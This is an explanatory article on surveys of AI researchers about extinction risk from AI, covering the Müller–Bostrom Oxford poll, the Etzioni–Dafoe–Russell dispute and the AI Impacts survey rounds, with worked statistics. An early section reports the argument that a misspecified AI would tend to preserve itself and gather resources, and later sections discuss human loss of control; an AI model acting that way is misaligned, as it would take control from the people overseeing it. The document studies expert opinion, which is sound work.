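# Surveys of AI researchers as evidence that extinction risk from AI is taken seriously

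## Why AI researchers were polled about catastrophe

Since 2012, several research groups have surveyed AI researchers, asking among other things how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity, including extinction. The best known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. Grace heads AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. An earlier poll came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. People who want governments and companies to act on the risk often cite the answers as evidence that those who build the technology share their worry. Critics question who answered and how the organisers worded the questions, and some doubt that AI researchers know more than anyone else about the chances of human extinction.

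### The claim and its reception

The argument behind the worry goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about the first "ultraintelligent machine". Suppose engineers build a machine with roughly human ability in every field. Since humans can design machines, it could help design a better one, which could design one better still, and the process might continue far beyond human ability. Bostrom called the result superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The danger comes from the machine's goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in 2014 that human values are very hard to specify, and that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective would still tend to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with whatever task it has.

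From about 2010 to 2014, the people who pressed this claim in public came mostly from outside machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Bostrom is a philosopher, as is Huw Price, who described in the New York Times in January 2013 how he came to the subject. Russell was something of an exception, but his three co-signatories on a May 2014 newspaper article were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article warned that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks.

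Mixed reactions to such warnings prompted the first poll. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a short report on the results, Müller and Bostrom (2014) wrote that there was "intense concern" in some quarters about machines that might match and then surpass humans within a few decades, while in others these issues were "ignored or considered science fiction". They said this split was why they wanted to find out how expert opinion was distributed. Their full account, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, omits the word "intense" but keeps the reference to science fiction.

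Most AI researchers had reason to see superintelligence as remote from their work. Müller and Bostrom write that general human-level AI had by then become a long-term guiding idea for most researchers, who worked on specific scientific and engineering problems, and that only a small minority pursued it directly. Someone working on face recognition, for example, could reasonably think that a warning about superintelligence concerned somebody else's subject. Others were more dismissive, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI's ambitions since the 1960s. He refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, telling them that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and that the exercise was biased and a waste of time.

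### What asking could settle

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology of its survey, Grace recalls that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential risk, that is, a risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Few had asked the some thousands of people in the field whether this was true. The assumption supported the charge that AI risk was science fiction. If advanced AI really threatened humanity, one would expect the people who build it to be among the first to notice, and because they seemed untroubled, the public could relax. The reasoning was sensible, and Grace grants that if nobody in the field had been worried, that would have been a strong reason for reassurance.

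Their answers would also carry a different weight from Bostrom's, because he had built much of his career on the study of existential risk. A typical author of machine-learning papers had not, and would gain little from telling a stranger that the field might end in disaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, says the main strength of expert surveys is that they capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of technical progress and its difficulties. It also warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. So it is only roughly true that the researchers had no stake in the claim. They may have their own reasons to think AI powerful or harmless, and the Oxford poll went partly to people who had attended conferences that its authors organised.

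The people who ran the surveys had a stake in the answers. Müller and Bostrom's invitation told recipients that their answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 and became a standard statement of the case for worry. Critics have therefore looked hard at who received the questions and how the organisers phrased them, though the organisers' stake does not make the answers false.

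A survey of this kind might support either of two conclusions, and much of the later argument comes from confusing them. The first is that AI researchers are concerned, a claim about people that a good survey can establish directly if the respondents resemble the field and understood the questions. How closely they must resemble it depends on the claim. A modest number of worried researchers is enough to refute "nobody in AI worries about this", but a claim about the typical researcher needs a sample representative of the whole profession.

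The other conclusion, that the danger is real, also requires that the respondents be able to judge such a danger, which careful sampling cannot show.

In their papers, the survey organisers distinguish what researchers believe from what is likely to happen. Müller and Bostrom stress that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article on two later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and advise against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. They still consider the predictions one important source of evidence among others.

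A page after their caveat, Müller and Bostrom nonetheless argue that the experts' opinions should be reason enough to study the impact of superintelligence before it is too late. They then argue more modestly that someone should look into it because they know of no compelling reason to expect that progress in AI will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. This second argument may well be better, but it doesn't rely on the poll.

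Grace defends the surveys on policy grounds. She writes that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about its benefits and harms. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. She wants readers to treat the figures as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, and thinks acting on the exact numbers is mostly a mistake.

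### Who asked whom

Computer scientists had been asked about machine takeover long before 2012. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported in 1973 on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. The poll included a question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Michie's summary, quoted by Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Hardly anyone seems to have followed this up for decades. Pollsters instead asked when human-level AI would arrive. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they knew of 19 such surveys, the oldest from 1972.

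Several small polls came shortly before the Oxford one. In 2008, participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire that covered AI alongside other dangers. Seth Baum and colleagues collected 21 responses at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 at another specialist meeting in 2011. Both of these polls were mainly about dates. People who attend such conferences already think the topic deserves their time, so the polls provided little evidence about the views of the wider field. Müller and Bostrom cited the narrow groups and small samples as reasons for conducting another poll.

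Six surveys followed between 2012 and 2024. They are grouped here because each asked, in slightly different words, how good or bad the long-run effect of highly capable machines would be for humanity. All of them also asked other questions, and in most, this one took up little of the questionnaire. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presented its 2016 survey chiefly as a way to help policymakers anticipate advances in AI. That survey asked about 32 milestones, including folding laundry.

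Details of the later rounds come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2025 journal article and, for the most recent round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so conference author lists serve as a list of people in the field. The two conferences that recur across the surveys are NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML.

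| Answers collected | Who ran it | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, FHI, Oxford | Four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence; members of the Greek AI association; the 100 most cited AI authors |
| 2016 | Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, from FHI, AI Impacts and Yale | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 |
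| 2019 (partly repeated in March 2020) | Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, a separate team led from the Centre for the Governance of AI | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018, and the respondents of 2016 again |
| 2022 | Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun for AI Impacts, Berkeley | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts, with co-authors at Bonn and Oxford | The previous year's authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR |
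| 2024 (published September 2026) | AI Impacts | The 2023 authors at the same six venues |

Neither "the Oxford surveys" nor "the AI Impacts surveys" fits all six polls, though people on both sides tend to use these labels for the whole group. The first poll was an Oxford project. The 2016 survey was a joint project with five authors. Three of them, including Grace, gave FHI as an affiliation, two gave AI Impacts and two gave Yale; some listed two affiliations. From 2022 the series was run from Berkeley. The 2025 article had nine authors, including five from AI Impacts and one from Oxford's computer science department.

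The 2019 survey is not part of the AI Impacts series, although Zhang and Dafoe had worked on the 2016 one. Zhang's team changed the definition of the machines it asked about, along with other wording, so AI Impacts regards much of its data as not directly comparable. In 2022, Grace tested which sender names brought more replies by emailing invitees under various combinations of Oxford, FHI, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation long associated with warnings about AI.

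### Ten invented answers

Most arguments about the results involve a few statistical terms, which a simple example can explain. Suppose a pollster asks fifty AI researchers for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Ten reply, and their answers in ascending order are 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 50 per cent.

The *mean* is the average: the answers add up to 100, so dividing by ten gives 10 per cent. The *median* is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5 per cent. The mean is higher because one person wrote 50. If that person had written 90, the mean would rise to 14 per cent and the median would not change. A reporter could also write that 40 per cent of the researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which is equally accurate but sounds much worse. Only two of the ten researchers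 answered 5 per cent, and two answered zero, so the median does not show that they agree.

The *response rate* is the share of people invited who answered, in this case ten out of fifty, or 20 per cent. A low rate does not by itself bias the result. If the forty who didn't answer hold the same mix of views as the ten who did, the result is about the same as if everyone had answered.

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Suppose all forty who did not answer privately put the chance at 1 per cent and ignored the email because the subject bored them. Then the true median for the fifty is 1 per cent, the true mean is 2.8 per cent, and the published figures are far too high. If the most worried people stayed silent instead, the published figures would be too low. No one can tell from the ten answers which is the case. Grace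 and colleagues named the problem in their report on the 2016 survey. They noted that researchers with strong views may be more likely to take part, so they left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation.

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased when its substance stays the same. Suppose the pollster asks the ten for the same probability again, this time as "one chance in how many?". Eight give an equivalent answer, but the two who had written 5 per cent, perhaps as a way of saying "small", now write one in a thousand. The median drops from 5 to 2.5 per cent, although no one has learned anything or changed their mind about AI. People who are asked twice may try to make their answers match, so Grace and colleagues gave different versions of a question to different random subsets of their respondents and compared the groups. A gap between two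 versions counts as a framing effect only if both mean the same thing. If one version is about "extinction" and the other is about "extinction or a permanent loss of human control", the second covers more outcomes, and a coherent respondent should give it a probability at least as high.

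## The Oxford poll of 2012–2013 and the 2016 dispute over it

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. In their abstract, they report that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. The most-cited AI authors gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent. Both figures come from the same table, but the first is larger partly because it combines the "bad" and "extremely bad" answers and partly because it includes other groups of respondents.

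### Four groups

One of the groups was the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. He and Bostrom wrote to them more than a year later and got 43 replies. Most of the participants were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted large claims about easy progress in AI. About 15 of them belonged to a workshop on philosophy and the web, and some of those who didn't reply came from that workshop.

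The poll also went to 111 people who had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities rather than skill at a single task. Müller and Bostrom hosted one of these conferences and organised the other. They announced the poll at the meeting, sent it out about ten days later and got 72 replies. People who attend AGI conferences mostly do technical work, but they hold the minority view that the field should aim for general intelligence directly.

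Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the remaining two groups did not know them. One was the Greek association for AI, which had about 250 members, all published researchers. They could not get individual addresses, so they wrote to the association's mailing list, and 26 members replied. The other group was the 100 most-cited AI authors in Microsoft Academic Search, an index of scholarly papers, with any who had died replaced by the next living authors on the list. Twenty-nine replied. These authors were older and more senior than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

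Response rates were much higher among people who knew the organisers. They were 65 per cent for the AGI conferences and 49 per cent for the philosophy conference, against 29 per cent for the most-cited authors and 10 per cent for the Greek association, so people who had attended the organisers' conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one invitation, but Müller and Bostrom counted the reply in both, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer people.

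Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline and only 20 gave philosophy, so this was not a poll of philosophers. On average, respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9. The sample was unusual mainly because it included so many people who thought general AI worth a conference. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same complaint in *SSC Journal Club* (2017), welcoming a later survey because, unlike Bostrom's, it did not oversample "experts at weird futurist conferences".

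### The questionnaire and the letter

Müller and Bostrom worried that loaded vocabulary would put some researchers off and attract others, so they kept terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their definition. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One recipient replied that they could not say what a typical human was, but eventually gave an answer. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

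The questionnaire had four questions about AI and three about the respondent. The first was about which research approaches might lead to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), mainly to make people think about what it would take before they estimated dates. Respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. Next they estimated the probability that machines far better than every human in most professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and within thirty.

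For the last question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The web form showed the running total in red until it reached 100.

The question assumed that HLMI would exist, so even respondents who thought it impossible were supposed to say how it would turn out. About 18 per cent of respondents ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Because the resulting figures leave out the chance that HLMI never arrives, they are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is overall. The questionnaire also did not define "existential catastrophe", which can mean the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction.

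The question was about HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom report the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence" and conclude that experts think superintelligence quite possibly bad for humanity. This conclusion goes further than the question allows. The most-cited researchers surveyed gave a median probability of only 50 per cent that machines would greatly surpass humans within thirty years of HLMI, so some of them may well have pictured a world with HLMI but no superintelligence.

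The invitation was less neutral than the questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom had kept loaded terms out of their definition, but in their covering letter to the most-cited authors they said the results would go into Bostrom's book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It is hard to say which way this pushed the results. The title might have drawn in people who shared the worry, or sceptics who wanted to register dissent. Müller and Bostrom encouraged the sceptics by asking for replies "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, and far fewer did.

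### How "one in three" depends on the mix

The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each group assigned to each outcome. Some rows add up to 99 or 101 because of rounding.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
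| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

AGI conference attendees gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 24 per cent, three times the 8 per cent given by the most-cited authors. They also gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability, 28 per cent against 20. Together, the two extremes received 52 per cent from the attendees and 28 per cent from the most-cited authors. The attendees expected general AI to matter enormously, for good or ill, which may be why they went to the conference. The philosophy conference participants' answers are harder to explain this way. Many of them doubted that AI would progress easily, yet they gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of only 41 per cent, the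 lowest of any group.

Müller and Bostrom call the two groups of conference attendees "theoretical" and the other two groups "technical". "Theoretical" fits badly, because they write earlier in the paper that the vast majority of the AGI attendees do technical work. The split also separates people who had come to the organisers' conferences from people who had not. With only four groups, we cannot tell from the poll whether a theoretical outlook, a prior interest in general AI or acquaintance with Bostrom and Müller accounts for the higher figures.

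The combined figure depends heavily on this split. Adding "on balance bad" to "extremely bad" gives 35 per cent for the philosophy conference, 36 for the AGI conferences, 19 for the Greek association and 21 for the most-cited authors. To pool them, one multiplies each figure by the number of replies and divides by the total:

(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 170 = 5,200 ÷ 170 ≈ 31 per cent.

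That is the "about one in three" of the abstract. No group actually averaged 31 per cent. Two groups were above it and two well below, and the result sits near the higher pair because they sent in about two thirds of the replies. Other ways of combining the same answers lead elsewhere:

| Way of combining the groups | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences alone | 36% | 24% |
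| All replies pooled, as published | 31% | 18% |
| Equal weight for each group | 28% | 14% |
| Weight by number of people invited | 25% | 12% |
| Most-cited authors alone | 21% | 8% |
| Most-cited authors and Greek association, pooled by replies | 20% | 7% |

Weighting by the number of people invited gives the pooled figure that would have resulted if everyone had answered and each group's average had stayed the same. None of these weightings is correct, because the four groups together do not make up any real population of AI researchers. Adding a third organisation's mailing list or a second AGI meeting would have changed the pooled figure again. The separate group figures are much more informative, and Müller and Bostrom deserve credit for printing them.

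The group figures are means, whereas Müller and Bostrom use medians for most of their other results, and the paper gives no measure of spread for this question. An average of 8 per cent among 29 people could therefore reflect a widely shared concern, if all of them answered 8 per cent, or the concern of a small minority, if four answered 50 per cent and the other 25 answered a little over 1 per cent.

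The results page on PT-AI, the philosophy conference's website, gives different figures from the paper, with 19 per cent for "extremely bad" and 15 per cent for "on balance bad". But the page's five averages add up to 110 per cent. Since respondents had to make their answers total 100, the paper's table is the safer source.

Some respondents also left signed comments. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Bart Selman called recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning" and wrote that scientists and policymakers would have to think about integrating them into society in a positive way. Concern of this kind is much weaker than expecting human extinction, but it might have led a respondent to put some probability on "on balance bad". This is one reason to be careful about adding the probability of that answer to the probability of "extremely bad".

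### The people who stayed silent

Müller and Bostrom recognised that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, might be less willing to answer. They gave the example of Hubert Dreyfus, who was on their list because he had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He declined, writing that discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI", and called the questionnaire biased.

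Dreyfus's charge of bias was only partly fair. He objected to talk of "imminent" superintelligence, but respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". Seven people chose "never" for the date by which HLMI would be 50 per cent likely, and 28 chose it for the 90 per cent date. Dreyfus had a better case on the impact question. Someone who thinks the whole notion of HLMI is a mistake cannot sensibly divide 100 per cent among its consequences, and could reasonably decline to take the survey.

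Most of the people invited had not answered. To find out what they thought, the organisers drew a random sample of 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited group, and pressed them by personal email to respond. The organisers left out the AGI attendees, who in their words appeared "already biased in the opposite direction", and the Greek association, where they could not tell who had replied. Three of the 28 responded. The two from the most-cited group gave a 50 per cent date for HLMI of around 2025, some 25 years before that group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave dates earlier than that group's mean but later than its median.

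Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The check was a good idea, but it provides almost no evidence, because 25 of the 28 still did not respond when pressed, and theirs are the answers that would be most useful. The comparison also covered only the dates. Müller and Bostrom do not report how the three late respondents answered the impact question, so the check doesn't help to show whether the people who declined were more or less worried than those who answered.

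### What Bostrom made of the poll

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) covers the poll in a few pages at the end of its opening chapter and gives the expected dates for all four groups. For the impact question, it includes a bar chart with separate bars for the most-cited authors and the combined sample. Bostrom warns that the samples were small and "not necessarily representative of the general expert population". He writes that the surveys allow no strong conclusion but suggest a weak one, that a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance, including some as bad as human extinction. He thinks they suggest, at the very least, that the topic is "worth a closer look".

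He also disagreed with his respondents, so his argument plainly did not rest on the poll. He thought their median estimates gave too little probability to HLMI arriving late. He considered extremely good and extremely bad outcomes somewhat more likely than they did, which put him closer to the AGI attendees than to the most-cited authors.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) called this treatment of expert opinion "notably clear and level-headed". He was a friendly reviewer, since Müller and Bostrom thank him in their paper for detailed comments on its drafts, but the book supports his judgement here. Bostrom writes more carefully in it than in the paper with Müller, which goes straight from the 31 per cent figure to a call for research.

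Supporters sometimes cited the smaller number. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported only the answers of the most-cited authors. He wrote that they were divided, giving an average probability of 40 per cent to "on balance good", the highest of any outcome, and "just 8%" to existential catastrophe. He doubted that such surveys should count for much, because people who build practical AI systems are not experts in long-range forecasting. He argued for acting early even if HLMI was not close, since making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. He also said that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to.

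### Etzioni's objection and his rival poll

Two years later, that last point became the subject of a public dispute. On 20 September 2016, Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who headed the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained about alarming news coverage and traced much of it to Bostrom. He wrote that Bostrom's "main source of data" on when human-level intelligence would arrive was a set of opinion surveys. He also argued that gloomy predictions often leave out how AI could help prevent medical errors and car accidents.

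Etzioni had his own survey data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the AI association AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Its single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when the recipient thought we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

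| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

As a poll about dates, Etzioni's survey was respectable. Its population, the fellows of a professional association, was more clearly defined than the Oxford poll's mixture of groups. Etzioni also received replies from 80 eminent researchers, compared with the 29 most-cited authors who had answered Müller and Bostrom. The invitation came from the fellows' own association, but the question named Bostrom and his book, so the poll was not entirely free of his influence.

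Etzioni then described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered the answers of 92.5 per cent of the fellows. From this he inferred that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity, although he had not asked the fellows about a threat.

### The reply

*MIT Technology Review* published a reply by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose argument about misspecified objectives had appeared in the earlier warnings. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which mentioned this in its notice of the exchange. The magazine's author note listed only his Yale post.

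Dafoe and Russell point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that a person can expect superintelligence in the distant future and still think it dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was counted among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have had to give the same answer, since he had written that the experts' dates were too early. Inferring a lack of worry from a late date is therefore a mistake, because it classes the two best-known proponents of the worry as unworried. Dafoe and Russell add that, by the same reasoning, one would dismiss the long-term dangers of climate change.

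They also argue that the two polls agree about dates, and the Oxford figures support this. The most-cited authors' median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2050, followed by an even chance of superintelligence within another thirty years. Anyone with those expectations would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016, since that meant after 2041. Etzioni's question also allowed only one answer, so it could not record a smaller chance of an early arrival. The most-cited authors' median year for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI was 2024, but a respondent who took that possibility seriously would still have chosen "more than 25 years".

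As evidence of concern, Dafoe and Russell reported from the Oxford data that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied had put at least 15 per cent on "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" together. The paper's averages do not show this. The figure partly addresses the problem with means, because it shows that the group's mean of 21 per cent was not due only to a few alarmed individuals.

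The figure is weaker evidence than their wording suggests, though. They write that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers", but he invited 100 and only 29 responded, so "more than half" may be as few as 15 people. A respondent could also reach the 15 per cent threshold without assigning any probability to an existential catastrophe, for instance by expecting HLMI to cause unemployment or strengthen dictators. The figure therefore refutes the claim that nobody in AI is concerned, but it doesn't show what most of the field thinks about extinction.

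Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that his article had offered "unique data on this topic", but did not address the objection that the data were about something else.

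Dafoe and Russell were right on the central point, and Etzioni's headline went beyond his evidence. But while they joke that he could as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI inevitable, they don't discuss the other quarter, who said it would never arrive. People with that view presumably see no danger from superintelligence, whereas Müller and Bostrom had told them to assume that HLMI would arrive. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of the most-cited authors held the "never" view and put the risk at zero, while the rest still averaged 8 percent, the group's average would fall to 6 percent. That effect is modest, and this is only a guide to its size because the two polls used different definitions and samples.

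Both articles have appeared under more than one title. AI Impacts lists Etzioni's as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is milder than the headline that Dafoe and Russell quoted. It lists their reply as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried", while the magazine's page has "Yes, We Are Worried". Dafoe and Russell were certainly worried themselves, but to show what "the experts" thought, either side would have needed to ask a broad sample of working researchers about danger. The two lists of eminent scientists were not broad samples because both favoured long careers. Müller and Bostrom had ranked authors by citations over all years, and AAAI usually expects a decade of contributions from its fellows.

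## The surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues sent a survey that included a question about the danger from AI to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. Across the four rounds of Grace's survey, the median probability given for human extinction or a comparable disaster was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question and the year. In the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang's team, the median was 2 per cent.

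### From guest lists to author lists

Müller and Bostrom had picked their four groups by hand, whereas Grace's team chose only the venues and the year. The team then listed everyone who had a paper accepted at those venues that year, including people who had never thought about superintelligence and people who considered it absurd. Anyone can look up the same authors, and the population surveyed is clearly defined.

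Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, about half the time that AAAI usually expects of its fellows. The surveys therefore mainly record the views of ordinary researchers, though a few respondents are eminent.

The choice of population can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a version of one of AI Impacts' extinction questions, adapted by the organisers. Before the event, the median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 per cent and the mean was 50.5 per cent, compared with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the conference authors. Some of this gap has other causes, since the Harvard organisers offered bands instead of a blank space, added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded"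 to the question and asked it more than two years later. But people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are a poor guide to what anyone else thinks about it, and polling the Oxford conferences had the same problem.

An author list leaves out researchers who don't publish. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at the venues on the list. Those researchers work most closely with the most advanced systems, and the survey doesn't show whether they are more or less worried than the rest.

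AI Impacts also added four venues in 2023. ICLR has a similar standing to NeurIPS and ICML, AAAI and IJCAI rank slightly lower and cover a wider range of AI topics, and JMLR is the leading machine learning journal. Grace and colleagues found that adding these venues had no notable effect on opinion, so they treat the survey rounds as comparable.

### One researcher's path through the 2023 survey

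In 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published a paper at ICML or the other five venues in 2022. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 92 per cent of them, 20,066 in all, and put the addresses in random order. The team offered payment to the first 1,003 people but not to the next 1,003. After comparing the response rates of these two pilot groups, it decided to pay everyone.

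The student was in neither group, so her invitation went out on 15 October 2023. It gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks. It offered her $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, depending on her country. If she did not respond, she got reminders until the survey closed on 24 October. In 2022, reminders roughly doubled Grace's response rate, from 8 or 9 per cent to about 17 per cent.

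The survey randomly assigned much of what each respondent saw, including whether they estimated the arrival of HLMI or of "full automation of labor". It defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Full automation of labor applied the same standard to every occupation.

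A second random draw determined how each respondent gave dates. Half named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of an event, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by fixed years. Each respondent kept the same format throughout, to avoid confusion.

About half the respondents then rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These included fake videos, rising inequality and dictators who use AI to control their populations. The survey first mentioned human extinction on the third page, in the long-run impact question, which went to everyone. As in the Oxford questionnaire, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

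The Oxford version of that last outcome had "existential catastrophe" in the brackets. The new example is clearer, because most machine learning researchers would have no settled idea of what an existential catastrophe is. But it is only an example, so a respondent who thought a permanent worldwide dictatorship was extremely bad could count it here too.

The respondent also answered more technical questions. She estimated when AI could manage four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, and answered questions on a few topics, again assigned at random. Near the end, she answered one of three versions of a direct question about the probability of extinction or a similar outcome. The last page covered her background. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached that page, and the whole survey took about 15 minutes.

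Beforehand, AI Impacts had tested the questions on volunteers, who explained aloud what they took each question to mean as they answered.

### Three versions of the direct question

All three versions ask for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

- In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances".
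- In the loss-of-control version, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

None of the direct questions is conditional on HLMI existing, so respondents who think it never will can answer zero. These questions therefore come closer than the long-run one to measuring the overall probability of the disaster, which is what most people want to know.

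The questions also cover more than extinction. "Disempowerment" would include a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them. Grace explains in her account of the method for AI Impacts that the team wanted to include anything that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people were still alive. Reporting the figure as "the chance of human extinction" therefore leaves out part of the question, and nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5 or 10 per cent stands for literal extinction. Grace suspects it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote in other disasters when they could and AI researchers often seem to worry more about those.

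In 2023, about half the respondents got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. Nobody answered more than one, so each version has far fewer answers than the survey had respondents. Few people skipped the subject. About 97 per cent of all respondents answered the long-run impact question, and 95 per cent answered one of the three direct ones. On average, 96 per cent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

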